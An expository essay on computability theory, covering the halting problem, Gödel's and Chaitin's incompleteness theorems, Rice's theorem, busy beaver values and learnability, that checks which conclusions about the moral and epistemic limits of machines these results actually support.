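# What computability theory does and does not show about an agent's knowledge of the world and of values

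## Programs, decidable questions and provable statements

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. It took shape in the 1930s, when Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post independently gave exact definitions of such a procedure. Church and Turing used their definitions to prove that no procedure can solve certain problems. The best known of these is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel had published a related result about proof in 1931, showing that no consistent and sufficiently strong set of axioms can prove or disprove every statement of arithmetic.

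These theorems are about programs and formal theories, but philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have drawn conclusions from them about what an agent, human or artificial, can know about the world or about right and wrong. What do theorems about programs imply about an agent's knowledge?

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) is a typical example of the inference from the undecidability of the halting problem to the claim that a machine cannot work out what is good. Passamonti states every moral problem in the form "given an action x determine whether or not x has moral property P", and adds that the verdict must fit the agent's earlier moral commitments. The essay treats an artificial agent as a Turing machine, an idealised computer. No Turing machine can predict, for every program, whether that program will halt. Passamonti concludes that a machine which has learned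 its moral principles from data can never guarantee that it will reach a decision in every situation, and takes that guarantee to be necessary for being a moral agent. Whether this argument works depends on exactly what the halting theorem rules out.

### Turing machines and computable functions

A Turing machine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it, has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, and it scans one square at a time. Its program is a finite table. For each pair of a state and a scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and the next state. In symbols, the table is a function δ from Q × Σ to Σ × {L, R} × Q, where Q is the set of states and Σ the set of symbols. For example, a program can have just two lines. In state 1 on a blank square, write 0, move right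 and go to state 2; in state 2 on a blank square, write 1, move right and go to state 1. Started on a blank tape, this machine prints 010101... forever. Machines that finish have a special halting state, which this one never enters.

A function is computable if a single program gives the correct output on every input after finitely many steps. The definition doesn't limit the number of steps or the amount of memory, so a proof that a function is computable may have no practical value. The program might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. For the same reason, a proof that a function is not computable holds no matter how much speed or memory is available.

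Turing also showed how to write any machine's table as a string of symbols, and designed a universal machine that reads such a string and carries out the program it describes. Programs can therefore take other programs, or their own text, as input, and the proofs below all depend on this.

### Decidable and semi-decidable problems

In computability theory, a "problem" is an infinite family of yes/no questions, such as "is n prime?" for every whole number n. The problem is decidable if one program answers every question in the family correctly. It is semi-decidable if some program eventually confirms every "yes" but may run forever on a "no". If one program confirms every "yes" and another confirms every "no", the problem is decidable, because running the two side by side always produces an answer eventually.

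Halting is semi-decidable because one can simply run a program and report "yes" if it stops. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which belongs to the same line of argument as Passamonti's essay, describes this as a one-sided solution. The method never gives an answer for programs that don't stop, since watching a program run for a year without stopping doesn't show whether it will finish tomorrow or never.

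### The halting theorem

No program decides the halting problem. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, gives a proof that takes a few lines.

1. Suppose that a program H takes the text of any program A and correctly reports whether A halts when someone runs it on its own text.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program A, D first runs H on it. If H reports that A does not halt on its own text, D stops. If H reports that A does halt, D enters an endless loop.
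3. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have reported that it does not; if D loops, H must have reported that it stops. H is wrong about D in both cases, contrary to the supposition.

A program that decided halting for all programs on all inputs would also decide the special case that H was supposed to decide, so no such program exists either.

This is a diagonal argument. Imagine a list of all programs, and a table whose nth row records which program texts the nth program halts on. D halts on the text of the nth program exactly when the nth program does not halt on it, so D's behaviour differs from the nth row at the nth place, for every n. D is therefore not on the list, which means that no such program exists. If H existed, D would be easy to write, so H cannot exist either.

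The proof also works on any actual program proposed as a halting tester. If we build D from it in the same way, the tester either gives a wrong answer about D or never gives one. But the case that defeats a tester depends on the tester, so the theorem doesn't give a single question that defeats every program. A second program can have the right answer about this D built in, and it will then fail on a different case, the one built from itself.

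Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many such attributions. The problem Turing studied was slightly different. His machines computed the digits of real numbers, so one that worked properly was never supposed to halt, and he proved that no program can decide whether a machine will go on printing digits forever. From this he derived that no program can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is very close to the modern halting problem.

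That derivation is an example of a reduction, which uses the undecidability of one problem to prove that another is undecidable. Reducing problem A to problem B means giving a computable translation that turns every question in A into a question in B with the same answer. A program that decided B would then decide A as well, so if A is undecidable, B is too. The direction of the translation matters, and informal arguments easily get it backwards. To prove moral questions undecidable, one would have to translate every halting question into a moral question. Translating moral questions into questions about programs proves nothing about how hard they are, because easy questions can also be translated into hard-looking ones.

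*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* uses a reduction from the halting problem that applies even to programs that finish quickly, within a number of steps proportional to the length of their input. If one instruction in each such program is marked, it is undecidable whether any input causes the program to execute that instruction. Given a program B and an input y, one can write a program that, on an input of n digits, runs B on y for n steps and executes the marked instruction if B has stopped by then. This program always finishes quickly, and some input triggers the marked instruction exactly if B halts on y. A limit on running time therefore does not make every question about a program decidable, because there are still infinitely many possible inputs.

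### Oracles and answers in the limit

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that answers any halting question correctly in a single step. Turing introduced machines with oracles in 1939, and logicians use them to measure how far beyond computation a problem lies. A machine with a halting oracle can decide the ordinary halting problem, but the argument with D also applies to machines with the oracle, so none of them can decide halting for all such machines. Repeating this step gives the arithmetical hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard problems in which each level requires an oracle for the level below. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this hierarchy in *On the Computability of AIXI* to classify how uncomputable an idealised learning agent is.

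The limit computable functions come just above the computable ones. A function f is limit computable if some program, given an input x and a stage number k, produces a guess φ(x, k), and the guesses converge to f(x) as k grows. For yes/no questions, the program may change its answer finitely many times before settling on the right one, but it doesn't signal when it has settled.

Halting is limit computable. At stage k, run the program for k steps and answer "yes" if it has stopped by then and "no" otherwise. If the program ever stops, the answer changes from "no" to "yes" and stays there. If it never stops, the answer stays "no", which is correct. The procedure therefore changes its answer at most once and always ends up right, but it gives no way to tell whether a "no" is final. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an "anytime algorithm", which can be interrupted at any moment for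 a preliminary answer. They also note that limit computability is the highest level of the hierarchy that an ordinary machine can approach. Some problems lie above that level, such as whether a program halts on *every* input. No program settles on the right answer to all questions of that form.

Whether a machine can know if programs halt therefore depends on what counts as knowledge. No machine can certify the correct answer to every halting question. But a machine can confirm every case of halting, and it can hold an opinion about each program that eventually becomes and stays correct. The theorem rules out knowledge for halting questions as a whole if knowing requires being able to tell which opinions are final, but not if true and stable belief is enough.

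### What a formal theory can prove

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference for which a program can check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A program can therefore check any proof, and can generate all the theorems by going through every possible text and listing the conclusion of each one that is a proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves the sentence or its negation.

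Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, states that every consistent formal theory containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, is enough. Theories that contain less arithmetic can be complete. Examples are Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition alone, and Alfred Tarski's theories of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry. For each of these, a program can decide what is provable. The theorem also requires that a program can recognise the theory's axioms. Without this requirement it would be false, because the theory that takes every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom is complete and consistent, though no program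 can tell which sentences those are.

A version of Gödel's theorem follows directly from the halting theorem, as both Oberhoff and *Turing Machines and Understanding Computational Complexity* (2012) explain. Let F be a formal theory that can express "program A halts on its own text" for every A, and suppose that everything F proves on this subject is true. If F were also complete, the following program would decide halting. Given A, it goes through all possible texts in order until it finds a proof in F that A halts on its own text or a proof that A does not, and it reports which one it found. It always finds a proof because F is complete, and its report is correct because F's theorems about halting are true. But no program decides halting, so F is not complete. This derivation requires F's theorems about halting to be true, which is a stronger assumption than the consistency that Rosser's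 theorem requires.

If a program halts, F can prove that it does by writing out the finite run step by step. So any sentence about halting that F can neither prove nor refute is about a program that runs forever. Oberhoff constructs an example. Let P be the program that, given the text of a program A, searches for a proof in F that A does not halt on its own text, and stops if it finds one. If F proved the sentence "P does not halt on its own text", P would find that proof when run on its own text and stop. F could then also prove that P stops, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove the sentence. The search then never succeeds, so P runs forever on its own text and the sentence is true.

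That last step depends on F being consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires.

### Two senses of "undecidable"

Logicians use "undecidable" in two ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Gödel warns against mixing them up. A problem is undecidable if no program answers every question in an infinite family. A single sentence is undecidable in a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it, and the clearer term for this is "independent of the theory". Independence is always relative to a theory, because adding the unproved sentence as an axiom produces a new theory that proves it. The article therefore rejects the popular summary that Gödel showed there are truths nobody can prove.

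For example, Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach zero. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that this result, Goodstein's theorem, can't be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. The theorem is independent of Peano arithmetic, but mathematicians know it is true because they can prove it from stronger axioms. The continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and there is no agreed evidence on whether it is true, false or neither. Some truths of arithmetic also can't be proved in ZFC, and establishing one of them would take principles beyond those mathematicians now routinely accept.

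*Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) connects the two senses with a computable translation that turns each question of whether a program terminates into a question of whether a certain sentence is provable. The problem of determining whether any given sentence is provable in the theory is therefore undecidable. This does not show that any particular sentence is independent, or that an independent sentence is unknowable.

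Arguments about artificial agents often draw on both undecidability and incompleteness. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) first applies Rice's theorem, which extends the halting theorem to properties of what programs compute, and infers that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of an AGI system is undecidable. It then applies Gödel's theorem and infers that a system may be safe even though the framework chosen to verify it contains no proof that it is. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, and Gödel's theorem shows that every suitable framework has some sentence it can neither prove nor disprove. Even together, the two theorems do not imply that the safety of a particular system has no proof.

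### Procedures and physical processes

The results so far apply to Turing machines and to theories whose proofs a Turing machine can check. Applying them to people or physical systems requires a further premise, and two quite different premises are both called the Church–Turing thesis.

The Church–Turing thesis, in its original sense, is that a Turing machine can compute any function whose values can be obtained by an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions and, if followed without error, produces its result in a finite number of steps. A human could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it requires no insight or ingenuity. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did this for a living, and Turing set out to analyse their work. The thesis is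 not a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal notion, but the case for it is very good. Church's and Turing's definitions were very different but picked out the same functions, and nobody has since found an effective method for anything that a Turing machine cannot compute.

The physical Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no physical process computes a function that Turing machines cannot. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separates it from what he calls the mathematical thesis and observes that the original arguments support only the latter. A clerk's inability to compute something by rote is no evidence about what a magnetic field can do. Robin Gandy, a logician and former student of Turing's, extended the analysis to discrete mechanical devices. He set out general conditions on such devices and proved that Turing machines can compute anything that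 devices meeting those conditions can, but he left analogue machines aside. The thesis could also turn out to be false. The encyclopedia's article on Turing machines cites a proof by Scott Aaronson and colleagues that the halting problem would be solvable with finite resources if closed timelike curves (paths through spacetime that return to their own past) existed. Few people expect to find such curves, but ruling them out takes physics as well as logic.

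Engineers built digital computers to execute programs, so an argument about these machines does not need the physical thesis, provided they receive no uncomputable input. An argument from the halting theorem to a limit on human minds or physical processes needs that thesis or another premise that would justify the same inference.

### Questions to put to an argument from undecidability

The definitions yield three checks for any argument that starts from one of these theorems and ends with a limit on an agent.

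1. What family of cases does the theorem range over? *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) contains the proposition that if an action is in fact good, nobody can decide that it is good. The proof models a good action as an arbitrary Turing machine and then cites Rice's theorem. But Rice's theorem excludes one program that sorts all Turing machines correctly, and the proposition is about whichever single action one has in view. By the same reasoning nobody could know that the two-line machine described earlier runs forever, and anyone who reads its table can see that it does.

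2. What is the agent required to do? The theorems concern a single method that gets every case in the family right and finishes each time. Passamonti requires a guarantee that the machine will reach a decision. A designer can provide one without predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs: let the machine deliberate for a fixed number of steps and then take a default action. The machine certainly halts. Its decision may be a bad one, and there may be no general way to test whether machines of this sort ever do some particular thing, as the example of the marked instruction showed, but those are different complaints from the one in the essay.

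3. What links the formal object to the world or to values? For moral questions the link would have to be a reduction, which assigns to every program an action that is good exactly if the program halts, together with some reason to think that agents face such actions. Passamonti assumes, and says openly that he does not prove, that a machine can encode moral reasoning. That premise leads from morality to programs, and the undecidability of halting does not travel back along it. For claims about physical systems, the link is the physical Church–Turing thesis or a proof that the system in question can embody every halting question, and one then has to ask how much of the real system the mathematical model leaves out.

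## Undecidable problems and single questions

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has been open since 1742. Yet whether it is true is a decidable question in the technical sense, as is every other single yes/no question. Either a program that prints "yes" and stops or one that prints "no" and stops gives the right answer, and a problem is decidable as long as such a program exists. Mathematicians just don't know which of the two programs is right.

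*Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper with an appendix on undecidability, contains a short proof that any finite list of yes/no questions is decidable. A list of ν questions has 2^ν possible patterns of answers, and for each pattern there is a program that looks up the answers in a stored table. One of these programs answers every question correctly. Only a problem with infinitely many cases can be undecidable, because no finite table can cover them all. The title of MIT Media Lab's *decidable doesn't mean we know how to solve it* (1998) is a fair warning that such a proof may have little practical use.

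So someone who calls a single question undecidable must mean either that it is independent of a particular theory or that nobody knows the answer. The argument with the two programs assumes that the question has a right answer. This is hardly in doubt for Goldbach's conjecture. People dispute it for the continuum hypothesis and for some moral questions, but computability theory has no bearing on whether those questions have right answers.

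Any program for an undecidable problem fails in infinitely many cases. If it failed in only finitely many, adding a table of correct answers for those cases would produce a program that is always right. Similarly, a formal theory that proves only true statements about an undecidable problem must leave infinitely many cases open. If it left only finitely many open, a program could decide the problem by using a table for those cases and searching for proofs for the rest.

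### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is one of many undecidable questions about programs. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on the input-output function that a program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. An example from *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) is that the program, given n, outputs the nth decimal digit of π. Having fewer than a hundred lines is not a semantic property, since a long program and a short one can compute the same function.

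The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Let L be a program that loops forever on every input. Suppose first that L lacks the property, and let Y be a program that has it. For any program A, we can write a new program that, on an input x, runs A on A's own text, discards the result, and then runs Y on x. If A halts on its own text, the new program computes the same function as Y, so it has the property. If A does not halt, the new program never runs Y and gives no output on any input, just like L, so it lacks the property. If a program could decide the property, we could therefore use it to determine which programs halt on their own text, and no program can do that for every A. If L has the property, the same argument works with a Y that lacks it and with "yes" and "no" swapped.

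The theorem rules out a single program that is right about the property in every case. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* draws a much stronger conclusion, that one agent cannot work out how another makes decisions from its source code. Commenters replied that people can still prove things about particular programs, for example that a program consisting only of "return 0" halts.

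Rice's theorem also permits a checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "unknown". A checker like this that always halts must answer "unknown" for infinitely many programs, by the argument about finite tables. But its designers can try to make that rare for the programs they care about. Another option is to restrict the programs. Coq, a programming language and proof assistant now named Rocq, accepts a function only if it can verify that the function always finishes. The restriction also excludes some functions that halting programs could compute, as a diagonal argument shows. If the programs of such a language are numbered p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the function that takes n, runs pₙ on n and adds 1 to the result is computable, because every pₙ halts. But it differs from each pₙ at n, so no program in the language computes it.

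### The busy beaver

The busy beaver function is a good test of how many individual cases can be settled when no general method exists. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of an uncomputable function. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. A program that computed S would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, because an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt. A computable upper bound on S would also solve it, so no such bound exists.

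Each value of S is nevertheless a particular whole number, and mathematicians have proved the first five: 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) quotes Radó's 1963 judgement that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady later proved the fourth value, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

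The candidate for the fifth busy beaver value, 47,176,870, dates from 1989, when Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after that many steps. The hard part was proving that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts. An online collaboration called bbchallenge began work on this in 2022, and in spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq.

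There are 16,679,880,978,201 possible programs with five states and two symbols. The proof fills in a machine's table only as the run reaches a missing entry, and treats machines that differ only in the names of their states as one. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. Each of them goes through a series of checkers that answer "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown", and the unknown cases pass to the next checker. In slightly simplified form, Blanchard and colleagues give these figures:

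| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine briefly and looking for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Four further checkers that look for proofs of non-halting | 6,011,759 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Conversion to a machine already settled | 24 |

A loop can be an exact return to an earlier configuration or a pattern that repeats further along the tape. The four other checkers work less directly. They look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and is closed, meaning that one step from any configuration in the set leads to another in the set. The machine can never leave such a set, so it never halts. The set can include many configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe than the actual run.

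Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. No computer could run that many steps one at a time, but proving that the machine loops doesn't require running them all. Coq checked the whole argument, so a sceptical reader has to trust Coq and a 121-line file that contains the definitions and the theorem. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a newsletter about this research, volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, in July 2026.

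Six-state machines are much harder to settle. Blanchard and colleagues counted about 33 billion of them, of which about 1,214 were still unresolved when they wrote. The best known of these is Antihydra, whose behaviour depends on a simple sequence that starts at 8 and replaces each term x by 3x/2 if x is even and by (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. Antihydra halts if and only if the number of odd terms so far ever exceeds twice the number of even terms. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this at less than one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that Antihydra runs forever, and such estimates have been wrong about other machines.

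Even a good description of a machine's behaviour may not be enough to tell whether it halts. The Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (October 2026) described a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built on the language model Gemini. The system found rules that summarise many steps at a time for 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean, but it is still unknown whether those machines halt.

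For machines with enough states, the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove the value of S, if those axioms are consistent. One can write a Turing machine that goes through all proofs from the axioms of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S for that number of states, since anyone with the value could run the machine for that many steps and conclude that it never halts. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents an early machine of this general kind, with 7,910 states. Its construction relies on a result of Harvey Friedman's for which there is no published proof.

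The current record is 215 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits it to Vladimir Reshetnikov on 21 October 2026; ten days earlier, the record was 432. Volunteers maintain the wiki, but it links to a machine-checked proof for the new record. Adding the axiom of choice makes no difference here. Assuming that ZF is consistent and its theorems about halting are true, the smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) is therefore between 6 and 215. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

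S(215) is still a computable number. Some program prints it, as with every whole number, and a stronger theory may be able to prove which program does. Press coverage often blurs this. According to Spektrum's *Fleißige Biber*, many experts had long thought that the fifth value might lie beyond the limit of computability. That value had to be computable too, but it was possible that nobody would find a proof of it, or that the usual axioms would not be enough for one.

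### Halting for almost all programs

Undecidability also leaves open how often the difficult cases come up. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that, for a common type of Turing machine, a fast program correctly decides halting for almost all programs. "Almost all" means that the proportion of n-state programs it handles approaches 100% as n grows.

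Their machines have a tape with a left end, and the computation breaks off if the head tries to move past it. Consider a random program with a very large number of states. Each of its first few steps will almost certainly take it to a new state, because it has used so few of them. The earlier steps don't determine what the program does in a new state, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. The head therefore moves like a random walk, and a theorem of George Pólya's implies that a random walk starting at the end of such a tape falls off it with probability 1. The typical program falls off before it repeats a state or halts, so running an n-state program for at most n steps is enough to detect this.

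The proof fails for a tape that is endless in both directions, because the machine's head has no end to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether the theorem holds for such machines. They proved a much weaker result for every type of Turing machine, which is that about 13.5% of programs (1/e², in the limit) contain no instruction to halt and a checker can easily recognise them. Even on the one-way tape, the proportion of programs that halt changes from 0% to 100% if falling off counts as halting.

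*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a problem "almost decidable" if it is decidable on a decidable set containing almost all cases. Whether a problem qualifies depends partly on how one writes the cases down. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that one can spread the cases of any undecidable problem among trivial ones until they make up a vanishing share of the total, without making any of them easier. They also note that most random strings of C++ code have syntax errors, and nobody would call C++ programs predictable for that reason. The theorem refutes the idea that undecidability makes most programs unpredictable, but it doesn't help with the programs people actually write, which are very different from random ones.

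### Devices with finite memory

Every actual computer has a finite memory, and halting is decidable for such devices. A device with n bits of memory, counting everything that affects what it does next, can be in at most 2^n states. If it runs without outside input and has not stopped after 2^n steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same steps forever. One program can therefore decide halting for all devices of this kind, whatever their size, by simulating each one and counting the steps.

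A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states. A computer simulating a billion billion steps per second would need more than 10^54 times the present age of the universe to go through them all. An ordinary laptop has billions of bits. Complexity theorists expect that no method is fast on every such device, though nobody has proved this.

An argument that applies the halting theorem to an actual machine thus has to idealise its memory as unlimited. That is often reasonable, since 2^n steps are as impractical to run as infinitely many. But the limit is then a practical limit on simulation. Skelet #1 takes far too long to simulate, but its behaviour is known because someone found a shorter argument.

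### Learnability and the continuum hypothesis

In 2019 Shai Ben-David and four colleagues published *Learnability can be undecidable* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They proved that a single statement is independent of ZFC. The title could suggest that no algorithm can tell what is learnable, but their theorem does not show this.

The learner in their problem sees points between 0 and 1, chosen at random from an unknown distribution concentrated on finitely many points. It must name a finite set that contains nearly all of the probability. It has to succeed with high probability, using a sample size that does not depend on the distribution. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, explains how this becomes a question about the sizes of infinite sets. Such a learner exists exactly if, for some whole number m, there is a rule that assigns a finite set to every m points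 so that any m + 1 points include m whose assigned set contains all m + 1.

For the fractions, m = 1 is enough. All fractions can be arranged in a list, and each one assigned the set of fractions up to and including it. For any two fractions, the later one's set contains both. The real numbers between 0 and 1 don't fit in a list, and whether a rule exists for them depends on how many there are. The infinite sizes are ℵ₀, the size of the whole numbers, then ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. A rule exists exactly if the number of reals between 0 and 1 is ℵₖ for some whole number k. It is consistent with ZFC that this number is ℵ₁, which is the continuum hypothesis, and then there is a learner. It is also consistent with ZFC that the number is larger than every ℵₖ, and then there is none. ZFC therefore neither proves nor refutes that a learner exists.

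A "learner" here is any mathematical function from samples to finite sets, whether or not a program can compute it. The news article in Nature, as Hart quotes it, described learnability as "whether an algorithm can extract a pattern from limited data", which turned a result about independence into one about algorithms. For algorithms, the question is already settled. Hart shows that no learner can be Borel measurable, a condition that allows for far more than explicit procedures, and concludes that no algorithm works. This holds whatever the size of the continuum. He also objects that the article called the continuum hypothesis a paradox, and that the paper itself claimed to use Gödel's incompleteness theorems when its proof does not.

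Some problems about learning are uncomputable. In *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability*, Caro (2021) starts from a Turing machine M and constructs a class of functions that is finite if M halts on a blank tape. If M does not halt, the class contains every yes/no function on the whole numbers that outputs "yes" for only finitely many of them. In the standard model of learning to classify from random examples, the finite class is learnable and the infinite one is not. A program that decided learnability for all computable classes would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. Caro notes that the 2019 theorem does not imply this result. Caro also constructs, for any suitable consistent theory, a class that is learnable although the theory cannot prove it. As with Rice's theorem, particular classes can still be easy to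 decide. For example, a machine that prints 010101... forever never halts, so the class constructed from it is not learnable.

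## Kolmogorov complexity and what theories cannot prove about it

Scientists and learning programs often choose the simplest rule that fits their data. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, defines "simplest" exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that, given no input, prints s and then stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. No string has a complexity much above its own length, because a program can always contain the whole string and print it.

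For most strings, no program is much shorter than one that quotes the string in full. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string, so at most a fraction 2^(−c) of the strings of n bits have a complexity below n − c (Shen 2011, *Are Random Axioms Useful?*). With c = 10, that is at most one string in 1,024. Mathematicians call a string random, or incompressible, if its complexity is close to its length. "Random" here describes the string itself, not the process that produced it.

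### The choice of language

K depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(s) and K_V(s) differ by at most c for every string s. The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. The interpreter followed by the shortest V-program for s is a U-program for s, so K_U(s) is at most K_V(s) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and neither interpreter depends on s.

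For short strings, the constant can be larger than the complexities themselves. If 20 coin tosses give 01101000110111100010, the result looks more complex than 01010101010101010101. But we can design a language in which the one-bit program "0" prints the coin-toss string, and every other program is a "1" followed by a program in the old language. The new language can do everything the old one could, and the complexity of every other string rises by one bit. The coin-toss string, however, has complexity 1, which makes it simpler than the alternating one. The same trick works for any string, so no finite string is complex in every language.

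Long strings are safer to compare because their complexities can differ by more. If c is 10,000 bits, changing the language can reverse a comparison only between strings whose complexities differ by at most 20,000 bits. The complexities of a million zeros and a million coin tosses almost certainly differ by far more than that. The Solomonoff prior, which favours observations that short programs produce, also depends on the choice of language, and so does any claim about how complex someone's values are.

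### Why no program computes K

Berry's paradox concerns "the first number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words", a phrase that seems to name that number in about a dozen words. Replacing names with programs turns the paradox into a proof.

Suppose that some program computes K(s) for every string s. A second program could then use it as a routine to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity is above one million. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. The second program consists of the routine, a short loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. If the routine and the loop take 50,000 bits, the whole program takes 50,020, yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises however long the routine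 is, because one can replace the million with a larger number, and doubling the number adds only one bit to the program. So no program computes K(s) for every s.

The length of a program that quotes s is an upper bound on K(s). Running all shorter programs in parallel lowers the bound whenever one shorter than the current best prints s. The bound can fall only finitely many times and eventually equals K(s), so K is limit computable. But some of these programs never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. As with halting, there is therefore no general way to tell whether the latest bound is final.

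A file compressor is a practical way to find such upper bounds. If it reduces a file to 200,000 bits and the decompressor takes 100,000 bits, this proves that the file's complexity is at most about 300,000 bits. A failure to compress a file is much weaker evidence that its complexity is high, because ordinary compressors detect only certain patterns, such as repetitions and uneven frequencies. They would hardly shorten the first billion binary digits of π, which a short program can calculate, or a well-encrypted file of zeros, which a program can reproduce from the key and the encryption method. Because compressed sizes give only upper bounds, the file with the larger compressed size may have the lower complexity. Chaitin (1975), in *Randomness and Mathematical Proof*, warned that, except in very special cases, the definition of randomness can't help anyone determine whether a given series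 of digits is random or only seems to be.

### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, from the early 1970s, extends this limit from computing complexity to proving things about it. Let T be a formal theory whose proofs a program can check. Suppose T can express statements of the form "K(s) > n", where s is a particular string, and proves only true statements of this form. Then there is a number L such that T does not prove "K(s) > L" for any string s. Yet the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

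The proof uses Berry's paradox again. A program can go through all possible proofs in T until it finds one that concludes "K(s) > L" for some string s, then print s and stop. The program contains a proof checker for T, a few instructions and the number L. If everything except L takes 10,000 bits, we can set L = 10,020. Writing L takes 14 bits, so the whole program is 10,014 bits long. If it found a proof that K(s) > 10,020, it would print s, so K(s) would be at most 10,014 and the proved statement would be false. T proves no false statements of this kind, so no such proof exists.

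If T contains enough arithmetic, we need only assume that T is consistent. Whenever "K(s) > L" is false, some program of at most L bits prints s, and T can refute the statement with a proof that traces the program's run.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that L is less than 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and language. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) supposes, for illustration, that L is about 5,000 bits for ZFC. Almost all 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above 5,000, but ZFC could not prove this for any particular one. It could still prove that most of them do, because the counting argument requires very little arithmetic.

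### Sentences more complex than the axioms

Popular accounts often turn the theorem into the claim that a theory can't prove anything more complex than its axioms. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make a similar mistake in arguing that no purely algorithmic theory can describe all of physics. They write that "any sentence S with prefix-free Kolmogorov complexity" above a certain constant is undecidable in the theory. ("Prefix-free" refers to a technical variant of K.)

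A theory can prove sentences much more complex than the theory itself. Let s be a string of a million coin tosses. The sentence "s = s" almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits or more, because a small change to any program that prints the sentence gives a program that prints s. Yet any theory with the ordinary rules for identity proves it in one line. More generally, every theory with infinitely many theorems has some above any given level of complexity, because only finitely many sentences are at or below that level. Don Fallis made this argument against Chaitin in 1996, according to *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023). Unprovable sentences don't have to be complex either. For example, Goodstein's theorem is short, and Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

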